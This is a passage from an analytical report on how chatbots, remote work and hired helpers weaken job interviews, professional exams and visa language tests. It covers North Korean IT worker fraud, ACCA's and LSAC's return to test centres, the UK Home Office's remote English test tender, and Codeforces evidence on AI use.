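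Revenue estimates point the same way but are just as rough. The United Nations estimated the scheme's income at $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, according to Gerut. The US Treasury put it at nearly $800 million for 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. Some of the difference may come from the two bodies' methods.

Possible causes of the growth include AI, remote work, hired helpers and better detection. The table compares how teams handled each task before chatbots with what AI and hired helpers do now.

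| Task | Before chatbots | With AI | With hired helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a persona | Forged papers, rented accounts | Generated photos and life stories | Owners lend their real accounts |
| Applying | Templates, bids in bulk | A tailored CV for every job | Freelancers apply by hand |
| Interviewing | Text chat or an intermediary | Answers from a chatbot, altered faces | Stand-ins on camera |
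| Doing the job | Trained developers, some subcontracting | Code and messages from a chatbot | Freelancers abroad |
| Hosting the laptop | Paid hosts | No substitute | Paid hosts, in more homes |

Remote work made the scheme possible. The workers can't appear in person at a foreign office, and the 2022 guidance noted that they relied on the anonymity of working from a distance. Remote jobs became much more common during the pandemic, which gave the workers more employers to apply to. Remote hiring also explains why they get salaried jobs at large companies as well as small freelance contracts.

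Hired helpers are nearly as essential. Without someone in the right country to receive the laptop, an operative would lose most jobs that come with one, no matter how well the interview went. The 2024 indictment shows that teams had long paid people to attend interviews too, so the FBI's recent warning describes an expansion of an old practice.

Of the three, AI is the only one the scheme is known to have operated without. The scheme earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year before chatbots, so AI can't explain why it exists, but it can explain part of its growth. The best evidence is about the volume of work chatbots make possible. They write a new CV for every advertisement, help one person run several personas and reply to colleagues at several companies in acceptable English. Applications that take less effort matter a great deal to a team that needs 2,200 of them to get one offer.

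The evidence that AI makes each interview easier to pass is much weaker. It consists of recordings of operators reading out answers, some of them wrong, and of Anthropic's inference from its logs. The Nisos team had AI help and still failed 284 of 285 interviews.

Records like the team's dashboard could test this better because they track interviews and offers. A researcher could compare operatives who read out generated answers with callers chosen for their English, or check whether a team's offers fell in the months after an AI company closed its accounts. The two companies in the 2024 indictment averaged about $9,400 a month per worker over a period mostly before ChatGPT, and the equivalent figure for a team that relies on chatbots would show whether AI has made each worker more productive.

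AI's effect on interviews may be clearest in jobs outside technology. The security company Huntress has found North Korean applicants moving into healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing, sales, and medical*. Years of programming lessons help little in a sales interview, where the employer mostly judges how the candidate talks. With a chatbot on the screen, someone with ordinary English has a better chance in that interview than they would have had in 2021. An operative who gets a sales job also gets access to customer records.

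## Which professional exams and certificates have become easier to pass dishonestly?

Employers who doubt their own interviews can rely instead on a licence or professional certificate, which is evidence that an outside body has tested the holder, usually on more material and under stricter rules than an interview allows. AI models can now pass most of the professional exams that researchers have given them. How much this helps a dishonest candidate depends mainly on where the exam takes place.

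### How AI models score

Researchers have studied finance exams most closely. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, a worldwide qualification for investment staff, has three levels of exam. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave AI models 980 practice questions covering all three. The six newest models passed every level. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 97.6% at Level I and GPT-5 got 94.3% at Level II. The best score on Level III's written answers was 92.0%. In 2023, other researchers found that ChatGPT failed the first two levels.

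The CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (Patel et al., 2025) uses estimates from earlier studies, such as 63% for Level III. An AI model also marked the written answers, and such markers may favour long ones. Neither problem seems large enough to change the result. The weakest of the six models averaged about 73% at Level III, and *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) reports that leading models passed practice versions of that exam marked by people.

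Medical and privacy exams give similar results. GPT-5 averaged 95.2% on the three exams that American doctors take for their licence, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), and the older GPT-4o averaged about 92%. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), GPT-5 scored 93.4% on the exam for the CIPP/US, a certificate in American privacy law. That is about ten points above the level the paper treats as a definite pass.

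Results on law exams outside the United States are more mixed. Five models reached the pass threshold of Taiwan's bar exam in *TW-LegalBench* (2026). The best was Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, so candidates could still get help if an AI company refused to answer exam questions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models wrote essays for the Thai bar exam, which has a pass mark of 15 out of 30. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, but the other five scored between 8 and 12. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on four Indian multiple-choice law exams, but that all five graders gave the human candidate a higher total on written papers.

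The accounting evidence is weaker because it is older. *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in some subjects of India's chartered accountancy exams and poorly in others. AI companies have replaced both models several times since.

Written legal argument is the main area where a candidate who copied an AI answer might still have failed in 2025 or early 2026. Even there, a cheat needs only to pass, not to outscore the best human candidates.

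### Why the exam room matters more than the model

Researchers typed the questions into the models. A candidate in a real exam has to get each question to a model and the answer back without anyone noticing. Let q be the chance of managing that, m the chance that the model's answers would pass, and u the chance that the candidate would pass unaided. If a candidate who can't reach the model falls back on their own knowledge, then

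chance of passing = q × m + (1 − q) × u

When ChatGPT failed the CFA exams, m, the chance that AI could pass, was close to zero, so even perfect access to it would not have helped. Now m is close to 1 for many exams, so the result depends almost entirely on q, the chance that a candidate manages to use AI during the exam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unskilled candidate has a 5% chance of passing unaided. That chance rises to about 90% if q is 0.9 in an unsupervised exam, about 34% if q is 0.3 under remote proctoring, and about 6% if q is 0.01 in a test centre.

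Nobody has published measured values of q, but unsupervised online tests are probably the easiest to pass dishonestly, followed by remotely proctored exams and then exams in test centres. Unsupervised tests include many course quizzes and the kind of training test on which EY's staff shared answers. Candidates can keep a chatbot open throughout, so they no longer need a colleague with the answer key. A remote proctor sees only part of a room that the candidate chose, whereas in a test centre the exam body controls the room and the computer.

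Other kinds of cheating don't depend on q. Candidates can send a proxy or buy the questions in advance, and exam staff can alter the marks. A test centre makes it harder to send a proxy, but it does little about stolen questions and doesn't protect against its own staff. In November 2026, Arkansas prosecutors charged the former head of the office that oversees the state's bar exam with 65 counts of tampering with public records. They allege that the official moved points between candidates so that some reached the pass mark, according to the Law School Academic Support Blog's *Can the Scores Be Trusted?* (2026). The official has not been convicted, and the case does not involve AI.

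### ACCA goes back to exam halls

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), based in Britain, has nearly 260,000 members and more than 500,000 students, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. It introduced remote exams during the pandemic, but in November 2025 it told students that it was withdrawing those exams in every country where it has exam centres.

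From November 4, 2025, students in those countries could no longer buy a remote sitting of ACCA's on-demand exams, which they can take at any time. Those who had already paid for one could still use it until it expired. ACCA's fixed-date exams there moved to centres from March 2026.

ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams*, a page of answers for students, says that ACCA has concerns about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves" and that holding fewer of them will help keep its checks effective. The page does not mention AI. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, was more specific in an interview with the Financial Times. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes her as saying that cheating systems were "outpacing" the safeguards, and that technology, led by AI tools, had pushed the problem to a "tipping point".

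ACCA hasn't published how many remote candidates it caught, how many of them used AI, or how either number has changed. The public evidence is Brand's judgement and a few anecdotes. One student told the Financial Times that candidates photographed questions and gave them to an AI, according to Semafor's *Accountancy exams go in-person as AI cheating soars* (2025). Brand presumably saw the internal case files, but an exam body also has reason to act before it has a count, because employers may stop trusting a qualification if they merely suspect cheating.

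ACCA still lets students in countries without an exam centre take exams remotely, because it wants the qualification open to them. A student who books as a resident of one country and then sits the exam in another loses the result and the fee. The Professional Diploma in Sustainability stays remote everywhere. Disabled students get their adjustments inside the centres. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, describes medical need as a ground for a remote exam, but ACCA's own page does not list it.

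Because of these exceptions, people can earn the same qualification under two levels of security, and an employer who sees only the qualification may not know which one applied. Anyone determined to cheat would now want to take one of the remaining remote exams, so ACCA has to check candidates' claims about their country as carefully as it checks the exam itself.

ACCA says the vast majority of its students already used centres, so withdrawing remote exams affected a minority, though it affected some of them heavily. PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025) reported complaints that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. Others blamed a cheating minority for spoiling remote exams for everyone else.

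### LSAC and the paid cheating services

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) runs the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. It offered the test remotely in the United States from May 2020 and abroad from that October. In August 2025 it announced that it would stop online testing in mainland China after the October session. Because LSAC had no test centres there, the decision ended the LSAT in mainland China for all candidates, including honest ones.

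LSAC temporarily suspended online LSAT testing in mainland China because of organised cheating businesses. Its executive vice president, Susan Krinsky, wrote in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that companies and individuals there were promoting cheating ever more aggressively and claimed to offer it for almost every standardised test. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters report, says the services charged $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. Some sold remote test-taking, and some paid groups to sit the test and memorise questions, which they then sold. The services also used hidden cameras to photograph both online and in-person exams.

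JD Journal's *Law Schools on Alert* (2025) reports that only a few hundred candidates a year were thought to be involved. Three hundred would be under 0.2% of the 173,094 tests that LSAC's *LSAT Trends* (2026) counts for the 2024–25 testing year. But the services sold scores near the top of the scale, where there are few candidates. By late October 2025, 951 applicants to American law schools for the following year had scores from 175 to the maximum of 180, so 100 bought scores in that range would have been about a tenth of the group. Spivey Consulting (2025), which advises law school applicants, concluded that the services had compromised the exam.

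In February 2026 LSAC extended the change, announcing in Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that almost all candidates, in the United States and abroad, would go to test centres from August 2026. Krinsky called this "another important deterrent" but "not a panacea". Remote candidates were also more likely to have technical problems that stopped them from finishing.

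LSAC reported that remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the score holds, which are scores that LSAC delays while it investigates them. A remote candidate was therefore more than one and a half times as likely to face a hold as a candidate in a test centre. A hold isn't a finding of cheating, though, and remote sittings may also produce more false alarms, for instance from a dropped connection or a noise in the next room. LSAC didn't say how many holds ended in a cancelled score, which would help show whether cheating or false alarms explain the difference.

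LSAC did not mention AI in any of its announcements. It complained about businesses that steal questions and provide expert help, both of which were possible before chatbots. AI may have made these services cheaper to run, since a model can replace the hired expert, and it gives candidates who can't afford $8,000 a way to cheat on their own. But nobody outside LSAC can say how much of the problem was due to AI. LSAC's decision is therefore good evidence that remote proctoring failed to stop paying customers of organised groups from cheating, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the failure. ACCA's leaders blamed AI but have released no data.

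### LSAT scores since the move

If cheating at home was common among top LSAT scorers, the share of top scores should fall once candidates have to take the test at a centre. The admissions consultant Mike Spivey raised this in February in the ABA Journal's *After cheating scandal, LSAT moves to in-center testing this summer*, saying it would be interesting to see how many people reach the highest score bands.

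The early numbers show no fall. LSAC's *Year To Date American Bar Association 2027 Applicant and Application Counts* (2026) compares applicants up to October 28, 2026 with those a year earlier, using each person's highest score.

| Highest LSAT score | Share of the 17,326 applicants with a score in 2025 | Share of the 18,244 applicants with a score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 170 | 82.0% | 81.1% |
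| 170–174 | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| 175–180 | 5.5% | 5.9% |

Both of the top bands grew slightly. The 2026 column mixes scores from before and after August, so the test centres may still have made a difference. For example, it includes applicants who took the test at home in June and applied in October. LSAC's *Interpreting Recent LSAT Score Trends* (2026) says that applicants in any one year usually come from two or more testing years.

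The same researchers also said in April that the share of scores at 160 or above had been growing for about seven years, so the rise began roughly a year before remote testing. They credit free practice material and more test dates, which let people retake the test. This trend could easily hide the effect of a modest fall in cheating.

A better way to look for cheating on the LSAT would be to compare the law school grades of people who took it at home and at a test centre. LSAC already matches LSAT scores with first-year grades and finds that the score is still the best single predictor of them. If home scores were earned honestly, a 172 from home should predict the same grades as a 172 from a centre. Lower grades for the home group would suggest that some of its scores were not earned. This comparison would also include successful cheats, whereas a comparison of people who took the test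 twice would miss them, because someone who has bought a 178 has no reason to retake it.

### What it costs to use centres

LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 99.7% of American candidates for the November 2025 test, one of its largest, lived within three hours of a test centre, and 93% lived within one hour. LSAC counted 35,465 candidates that month, including some abroad, so roughly 100 people lived more than three hours away and up to about 2,500 lived more than one hour away.

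LSAT takers who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a test centre with available seats can ask to test at home. So can those whose disability adjustments would disturb a shared room, such as having someone read the questions aloud. Krinsky says in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that people who test at home face extra security and a live human proctor.

Travel time is only part of the burden on candidates. A candidate two and a half hours away gets no exception and may need a hotel room, a day off work and somebody to drive. The exam body also needs enough seats. In August 2025, 26,559 people took the LSAT, 39% of them remotely, so about 10,000 more people would have needed a place in a centre if the test had been in person only. LSAC aimed for more than 32,000 seats in August 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August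 after China cheating scandal*. The registration fee rose by $5, to $253, though LSAC did not attribute the rise to in-person testing.

These are modest burdens for a test that people take once or a few times, in a rich country with a large commercial network of centres. They are a poor guide to what a candidate faces in a country with one centre or none. A qualification such as ACCA's involves many separate exams, so the student with the 280-mile journey has to repeat it for each one.

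### Who still allows exams at home

Brand told the Financial Times that very few high-stakes exams still allowed remote supervision, but some of the accountancy bodies most similar to ACCA do. In 2024 the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales said it was receiving more and more reports of cheating, but it and its Scottish counterpart still held some exams online, according to The Accountant. In January 2026 Kingsley Napley described the English institute's policy as unchanged.

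The Association of Taxation Technicians, another British body, kept its online exams but now explicitly bans AI tools, requires webcam monitoring, and can disqualify offenders. Candidates can no longer claim they didn't know AI was forbidden, and the ban probably deters people who would be ashamed or afraid to break it. But it doesn't help proctors notice determined cheats, and hired impersonators were already breaking the rules.

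Home exams help people who live far from a centre, care for children, or have a disability that makes travel hard, and they cost less to run. Kingsley Napley asks whether exam bodies can afford centres, staff and logistics in the long term. ACCA accepts part of this argument, since it makes exceptions for countries where it has no centre, preferring a less secure exam to none. That seems reasonable when the alternative is to shut out everybody in a country, as LSAC had to do in mainland China.

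The same reasoning applies to many information technology certificates. CompTIA, whose certificates are common among support and security staff, began letting people take its exams at home in 2020. Its candidates often have full-time jobs and want a certificate quickly. Home testing is awkward for security, though, because the certificates help people get jobs running other people's computers.

Home exams also suit applicants hiding abroad, who can get a genuine certificate in a false name to support an invented career. At a test centre, somebody has to turn up in person, show an identity document and usually be photographed. North Korean teams pay stand-ins to take drug tests and give fingerprints, so they could also pay one to sit an exam, but the stand-in would need to know the subject or have some way to get answers into the room.

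### What else stands behind a licence

ACCA and LSAC wanted to protect honest students and the reputation of their exams, and neither mentioned people with hostile intent. How much weaker exams affect security depends on what each qualification lets a dishonest holder do and what other checks that person had to pass.

| Qualification | What a dishonest holder could harm | Checks other than the exam |
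|---|---|---|
| US doctor or nurse | Patients, drug supplies | Approved training with supervised clinical work |
| US lawyer | Clients' money and secrets | In most states a law degree and a review of character |
| ACCA accountant | Company accounts and payments | Ethics module, practical experience |
| CFA charterholder | Clients' investments | Degree, three years' experience |
| CISSP holder | Company networks | As a rule, five years' paid work |
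| Entry-level IT or privacy certificate | Computer systems, personal data | Usually none |

The table omits the LSAT because it doesn't license anyone. Someone who buys a score must still finish three years of law school, pass a bar exam and, in most states, pass a character review. Cheating wrongs the honest applicant who loses a place, but the cheat is many years away from handling clients' money. LSAC's return to test centres was one of the largest recent moves of its kind, but it probably did very little to keep dangerous people out of the legal profession.

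Doctors and nurses could do the most direct harm, but their exams are among the harder ones to cheat in with AI. The Florida diploma buyers, for example, still had to take the nursing exam in a test centre. A hostile person who passed a medical exam with a chatbot's help would still need years of supervised work in hospitals, where colleagues would see how skilled they were.

Those further checks can also fail, and then the exam matters a great deal. It was the only test of skill left for the Florida diploma buyers, and it stopped most of them in the first case. If they could have taken it at home with today's models, most might now have licences. Practical experience can be faked too, since proof of it often depends on an employer's signature, and North Korean operatives already act as references for each other.

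A character review comes closer to assessing intent. Reviewers typically check for past criminal convictions, serious debts and dishonesty at university. This can stop someone with a bad record, but not a newcomer with a clean one or anyone using a clean person's identity. Supervised practice is probably better protection against hostile people, because it takes a long time and happens in front of witnesses.

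The certificates in the last row of the table are in the weakest position. A person can often earn one at home, without a degree, a supervisor or a record of past work, in a subject where AI models score far above the pass mark. The certificate alone doesn't give access to any system, since an employer still has to hire the holder and provide a login. But a small company without technical staff may treat it as the main evidence that an applicant for an administrator's job knows the work. Such a company has more to lose from a cheated exam than a hospital or a law firm does, and it is less likely to have another check in place.

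## Can language tests still protect immigration decisions?

While ACCA and LSAC were bringing candidates back into exam halls, the British Home Office was planning to let visa applicants take their English tests at home. It wants to replace the current tests, which applicants take at supervised centres, with a single "fully remote" test. The contract is worth up to £816 million.

### What a visa language test is for

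Governments ask migrants for proof of language mainly to check that they can work, study and manage everyday life. UK Visas and Immigration's *Prove your English language abilities with a secure English language test (SELT)* (2020, updated June 2026) sets out Britain's rules. Skilled workers and students who need a test must take one covering reading, writing, speaking and listening. Partners, parents and people applying for settlement (permanent residence) or citizenship take one covering only speaking and listening. A result counts only if the candidate took an approved test at an approved location in the previous two years.

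The test also ties a person to an application. Candidates prove their identity on the day, and those who pass get a reference number to enter on their visa form. UK Visas and Immigration then checks the score in the test provider's online system, so applicants don't submit a certificate and have no reason to forge one. Only the identity check links the test record to a person, so if a proxy gets past it, the later steps will confirm a score the applicant didn't earn.

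The Life in the UK Test, which many applicants for settlement or citizenship must also pass, works the same way. Candidates answer 24 questions based on an official handbook, which anyone, hostile or not, can learn. But they must attend a test centre in person, bring the original identity document they booked with, and have their photograph taken.

A language test does little to stop a hostile person who already speaks English, or one who wants only a short visit, since visitors don't have to take it. Its main security value is that staff see the applicant's face and documents.

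Cheating is also becoming more tempting because the government is raising the standard. It announced a new framework for settlement on November 2, 2026, with a higher English requirement, and UK Parliament's *Immigration* (2026) records a minister's answer that applicants must meet it without extra public funding for lessons. The question was about level B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale from A1 to C2. An honest learner may need many more months of study to reach B2 from the level below, while a candidate who reads out a chatbot's answers needs hardly any more effort, because a chatbot writes at B2 as easily as at any other level.

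### How the plan became "fully remote"

The Home Office's first tender, in August 2024, described invigilators and identity checks at physical test centres, according to the international education publication The PIE News (2025). In July 2025 the Home Office asked companies whether remote testing was workable. The Home Office (2025) tender notice that December asked for a test that people could take in any location they chose, "provided secure test conditions are met". In January 2026 the Home Office added that bidders could propose exceptions only where local constraints, such as a country's laws or technology, prevented remote testing.

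| | Current tests | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Five approved providers, each with its own test | One supplier, running a test the Home Office owns |
| Where people take it | Approved test centres | Wherever the candidate chooses, if conditions are secure |
| Identity check | In person, on the day | Two stages of identity verification |
| Supervision | Staff in the room | Monitoring of the session, partly by AI |

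The £816 million estimate includes tax and covers up to eight years. Without tax it is £680 million. The PIE News reported in July 2025 that the Home Office had already cut its estimate from £1.13 billion to £680 million while it was still asking whether remote testing would work. The published estimate therefore didn't fall when the department committed to home testing, though officials may have had home testing in mind when they made the earlier cut.

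Price accounts for 40% of each bid's score and quality for 60%. The 60% for quality includes 4% each for identity verification, integrity and security (12% in total), 10% for wider benefits to society, which British procurement calls social value, and 1% for the bidder's approach to AI. If the scores add up, a bidder that gets 6 out of 10 instead of 9 on each of identity verification, integrity and security loses only 3.6 points out of 100, and could recover them with a lower price.

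Those weights may understate the importance of security, because bidders must also reach minimum scores on questions the Home Office considers critical. The notice doesn't list those questions or the minimum scores. If security is among them and the minimum is high, an insecure bid will fail regardless of its price or other scores.

### The government's case

In the Home Office's written answer *Immigration* (March 6, 2026), the minister Lord Hanson listed the expected benefits as easier access, stronger protection against fraud, and better value for applicants and taxpayers.

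The simplest argument for home testing is that it spares people a long journey to a test centre, although they then need a reliable computer and internet connection, and a private room.

The argument about cost is harder to check. PrepEx, which sells test preparation, reports in *HOELT news* (2026) that ministers promised a regulated fee in September without giving an amount. In *Britain should not gamble its borders on at-home English tests* (2026), Blake Stephenson, an opposition Conservative MP, quotes ministers as expecting a "net positive benefit to the public purse" and suspects the government of trading security for income. The quoted phrase could equally refer to lower running costs.

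Five providers currently check identities and run test centres in many countries. In the Home Office's *Visas* (2026), the minister Mike Tapp said the new service would strengthen identity management and give the department "much greater visibility and control". The 2014 visa test fraud lends his argument some support, because staff at the test centres took part in it, and a home test has no local staff to bribe. If the supplier recorded every session on video, investigators could also review the candidate's face, voice and typing later. After the 2014 scandal they had only voice recordings, and they wrongly accused some people.

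Moving the test to people's homes doesn't remove corruption entirely, because somebody still has to watch the sessions, and suppliers may hire outside companies to do it. Testing at home also gives candidates control of the room. AI can write essays, answer reading questions, and caption and translate a listening test. Speaking is harder to fake with text alone, because a candidate who reads out a generated answer still uses their own pronunciation. To cheat on the speaking section, someone with very poor English would probably need a proxy, perhaps with an altered face, or voice-changing software.

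### What ministers told Parliament

Members of both houses have asked how the government will know whether the test is secure. Baroness Spielman asked how it would monitor fraud and how much fraud would make it reconsider. The Home Office replied in *English Language* (2026) that it would treat every case swiftly and seriously. Spielman then asked whether ministers would now answer the question. On February 5 the Home Office (2026) gave more detail but still did not say how much fraud would make it reconsider.

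That second answer promised up to 15 months of operational, security and technical testing before launch. It also listed two-stage identity checks, active monitoring, tamperproof systems, annual independent audits and "mystery shopping". When another member asked about a trial, the Home Office pointed to its discussions with companies and to later testing. In April, it said the specification also requires a contingency plan in case someone finds a technical way round the security.

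Mystery shopping is the most useful item on the list, because it could measure how often people who try to cheat at home succeed, a figure nobody has yet published. The number of shoppers matters a great deal. If 50 people tried to cheat and the supplier caught them all, it could still be missing about 6% of cheats, because at that rate it would have roughly a one in 20 chance of catching 50 in a row. If it caught 300 out of 300, the highest plausible miss rate would fall to about 1%. The shoppers would also have to use the same methods as paid cheating services, not just glance at a phone.

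All the safeguards in the February answer are aimed at cheats, and none lets honest people appeal if the system flags them by mistake. If few candidates cheat, the system could flag as many honest people as cheats even with a low error rate. False accusations of cheating have already done serious harm in Britain.

### Objections from the companies with test centres

The owners of IELTS, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the British Council and the education company IDP, announced on March 17 that they would not bid for the Home Office tender because the plan did not meet their standards on security, quality and integrity (IELTS, 2026). They said they would reconsider if the tender changed. A spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the plan relied on "unproven technologies and practices" (*IELTS pulls Home Office bid over remote testing security fears*, 2026).

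IELTS may have given up little by passing up a chance at an £816 million contract, so the decision may be weaker evidence of its sincerity than it seems. Its experience of running supervised tests around the world would help it less in a competition for a home test, so it may have expected to lose. It also earns money from the current system, which the Home Office test would replace. And tests taken in centres can go wrong for reasons other than cheating, as Ofqual's fine over IELTS marking failures showed.

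In May, Cambridge English, which belongs to one of the IELTS partners, published *Remotely delivered language assessment*, a report on home testing by Lee, Isbell and Kremmel. They write that remote tests are more vulnerable to malpractice because the provider has less direct control, though test centres are "not immune". Their ranking of supervision runs from an honour code with nobody watching, through recordings that staff review later, up to a live proctor assisted by AI. They consider reviewing recordings a robust option for some tests, but only a live proctor can step in during the exam.

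The report by Lee and colleagues is milder than the news coverage of it. They write that they are not arguing against remote testing, and they list advantages such as less travel and less anxiety. But according to Times Higher Education's *Remote English language testing 'not yet fit for purpose'* (2026), they also advise keeping test centres as the preferred option for now, partly because some weaknesses are not yet fully understood. Cambridge English's *Can at-home English tests be trusted for consequential decisions?* lists the threats as impersonation, outside help, stolen questions, deepfake audio and video, and hidden connected devices.

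Two of their points deserve attention regardless of who makes them. AI monitoring tools can work less well on groups who were underrepresented in the training data, and may flag their normal behaviour as suspicious. That is a serious problem for a visa test, whose candidates come from all over the world. Some disabled candidates may also be worse off taking the test at home, because a test centre can provide help, such as a scribe, that a remote test cannot.

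Lee and colleagues also want providers to show that home and centre scores are comparable. That is sensible for measuring English but a weak test for cheating. If 3% of home candidates cheated and each gained two bands on a nine-band scale like IELTS's, the average home score would rise by only 0.06 of a band, which a provider could easily mistake for chance.

Cambridge benefits if governments distrust home tests, so the better evidence for its view comes from outside the language-testing business. LSAC and ACCA had no stake in the visa contract and had invested in remote exams, but both gave most of them up.

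### Where the procurement stands

The Home Office had expected to choose a supplier by November 16, 2026 and start the contract on December 1. On November 25 it told the House of Lords that it was still assessing bids, and no award notice had appeared by the next day, according to PrepEx's *Who will win the £816 million HOELT contract?* (2026). The Lords also discussed bidders' identity checks, according to the guide. No official list of bidders is public, but The PIE News' *MPs slam HOELT as debate over international students continues* (2026) reported in June that several leading providers were still competing.

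The timetable from January put the launch in late 2027 or early 2028, so applicants will keep going to test centres for at least another year. IELTS stays on the approved list in the meantime. The Home Office could still change its plans, since the tender lets it amend or withdraw any part of the process.

### Duolingo, Australia and Canada

Duolingo, an American language-learning company, already sells an English test that people take at home. It has welcomed the Home Office's choice of remote testing, though PrepEx found no confirmation that it made a final bid. British universities have some freedom to choose which English tests they accept from foreign students. In a Home Office survey of 144 universities and colleges, a quarter accepted Duolingo's test and 99% accepted IELTS, according to Times Higher Education's *'Worrying' number of unverified English tests accepted in UK* (2026).

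In the same survey, 12% of respondents had never come across fraud in English tests, and 71% came across it rarely, very rarely or almost never. But universities can report only the fraud they notice. About half had a written policy for detecting and preventing it, and 16% had no process for reporting back on how good enrolled students' English was. The published figures also don't separate home tests from tests in centres, so they can't show which kind attracts more cheating.

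Pamela Baxter of IELTS told Times Higher Education that there was growing evidence linking "unverified" tests to visa fraud, but the article gives no figures. It also mentions studies in which students who entered with such tests were more likely to struggle with their courses. Even if that is right, cheating may not be the reason, because a shorter test that measures fewer skills would admit weaker students who answered honestly. The University of Cambridge, for example, decided not to accept the new version of TOEFL from undergraduates in 2026 because it doubted that the results would show enough about a student's English, and it did not mention fraud. Cambridge also has a commercial interest, because it owns one of the IELTS partners.

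Stephenson says the Australian and Canadian immigration authorities have both rejected fully remote English tests. In April the Home Office told Parliament that it had reviewed both countries' approaches, but it didn't explain why it had reached a different conclusion. It also said its test would be one of the first of its kind used by any government for immigration. Britain therefore can't rely on another country's fraud figures, and the first good data on a remote visa test will probably come from its own applicants.

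### Fluency as a warning sign

Employers, landlords and officials have long judged people's language without a formal test. An applicant who claimed to be from Ohio but whose writing read like a bad translation was likely to be questioned. This check took no extra effort, and an impostor needed years of study or a good accomplice to pass it.

In their July 2026 joint alert on North Korean workers, the governments still tell employers to check the profile of someone who claims to be a local for errors and unnatural phrases that suggest poor machine translation. But the FBI's published text immediately adds that the workers may use translation services or large language models to write convincing profiles and messages.

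A small calculation shows how much that caveat matters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are impostors, and that awkward writing used to appear in six of the impostors' applications and 50 of the 990 honest ones. About one in nine awkward applications then came from an impostor, which was enough to justify a phone call. If chatbots leave only one impostor's application awkward and the honest ones stay the same, the figure falls to one in 51. An employer who keeps rejecting awkward applications will turn away 50 honest people, many of them probably immigrants, to stop one impostor.

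Polished writing could even become a sign of fraud, because a professional fraud team has good reason to polish every message, while an honest applicant may write a quick reply without help.

In theory, countries with less widely studied languages should lose the most protection. An organisation that wants to place impostors in American companies can recruit from the many people who know English. To place them in Japanese companies, it once needed people who could write natural Japanese, which few foreigners can do. Chatbots and translation tools produce text in both languages at about the same price, so Japanese companies may have lost a barrier that American companies never really had.

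The public evidence for this is thin. Japan has issued its own advisory on North Korean workers, and in August 2025 it joined the United States and South Korea in a statement about them, so its government considers its companies at risk. But the joint statement gives no figures by country or year that would show whether the fraud grew in Japan after translation improved. It also describes third parties who supply identity documents for an account or even meet the client in person, so a worker can get past the language barrier by paying a local speaker, without any software.

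Freelance websites could help show whether translation tools opened Japan to this fraud. If the tools did, the share of accounts closed for false identity should have risen faster after 2022 on Japanese sites than on English-language ones. The sites would have to allow for changes in their own checks.

Employers can still compare how someone writes with how they speak. An applicant who sends polished emails but struggles on an unscripted call may well be using software, or may be one of several people sharing the account. But many honest migrants also use chatbots to write better than they speak, so a mismatch justifies further questions but is a poor reason to reject someone.

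## Can skill tests be repaired?

Employers, universities and exam bodies are trying four main repairs. They supervise candidates to prevent AI use, try to detect AI help, ask candidates to explain their work live, or allow AI and measure what the person adds. All four aim to make the tests measure skill again. How much security they restore depends on how many hostile applicants lack the skill.

Suppose again that 100 hostile people apply, that 80 of them are unskilled, and that AI help has cut the number the test stops from 72 to 24. A complete repair would stop 48 more. But if 80 of the 100 are trained operatives who would pass either way, the test stops 18 of the other 20 without AI help and six with it, so the same repair would stop only 12 more.

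### Programmers with and without AI

The most detailed evidence on supervision comes from competitive programming, where people race to solve short, difficult coding problems. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where anyone can practise and enter rated contests from home, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces has banned AI in those contests since September 2024, but it can't check whether people obey.

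Yao matched 2,480 of the users to the finals of two supervised competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, for individuals. The competitions' published rules ban personal devices and outside help, which keeps out chatbots even though the rules don't mention AI.

Codeforces doesn't record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs in users' practice that they were pasting problems into a chatbot. These users should solve more problems on the first try, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries, because it is hard to fix code that someone else wrote. Yao used this AI-like pattern in three comparisons.

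| What Yao compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Practice habits of people who joined before and after AI coding tools appeared | Newer users moved towards the AI-like pattern, and their first-try success rose about six percentage points more than that of the longest-standing users | The groups were already drifting apart before ChatGPT, and the gap was widest on harder problems, which AI handled worst |
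| The AI-like pattern and later gains in Codeforces rating, for 6,690 users | Among non-finalists, a pattern one standard deviation stronger went with a gain 18 points smaller, about 6% of the average gain. Finalists showed no clear link | More finalists than others dropped out of the data. When Yao included less active users, finalists with a stronger pattern also gained less |
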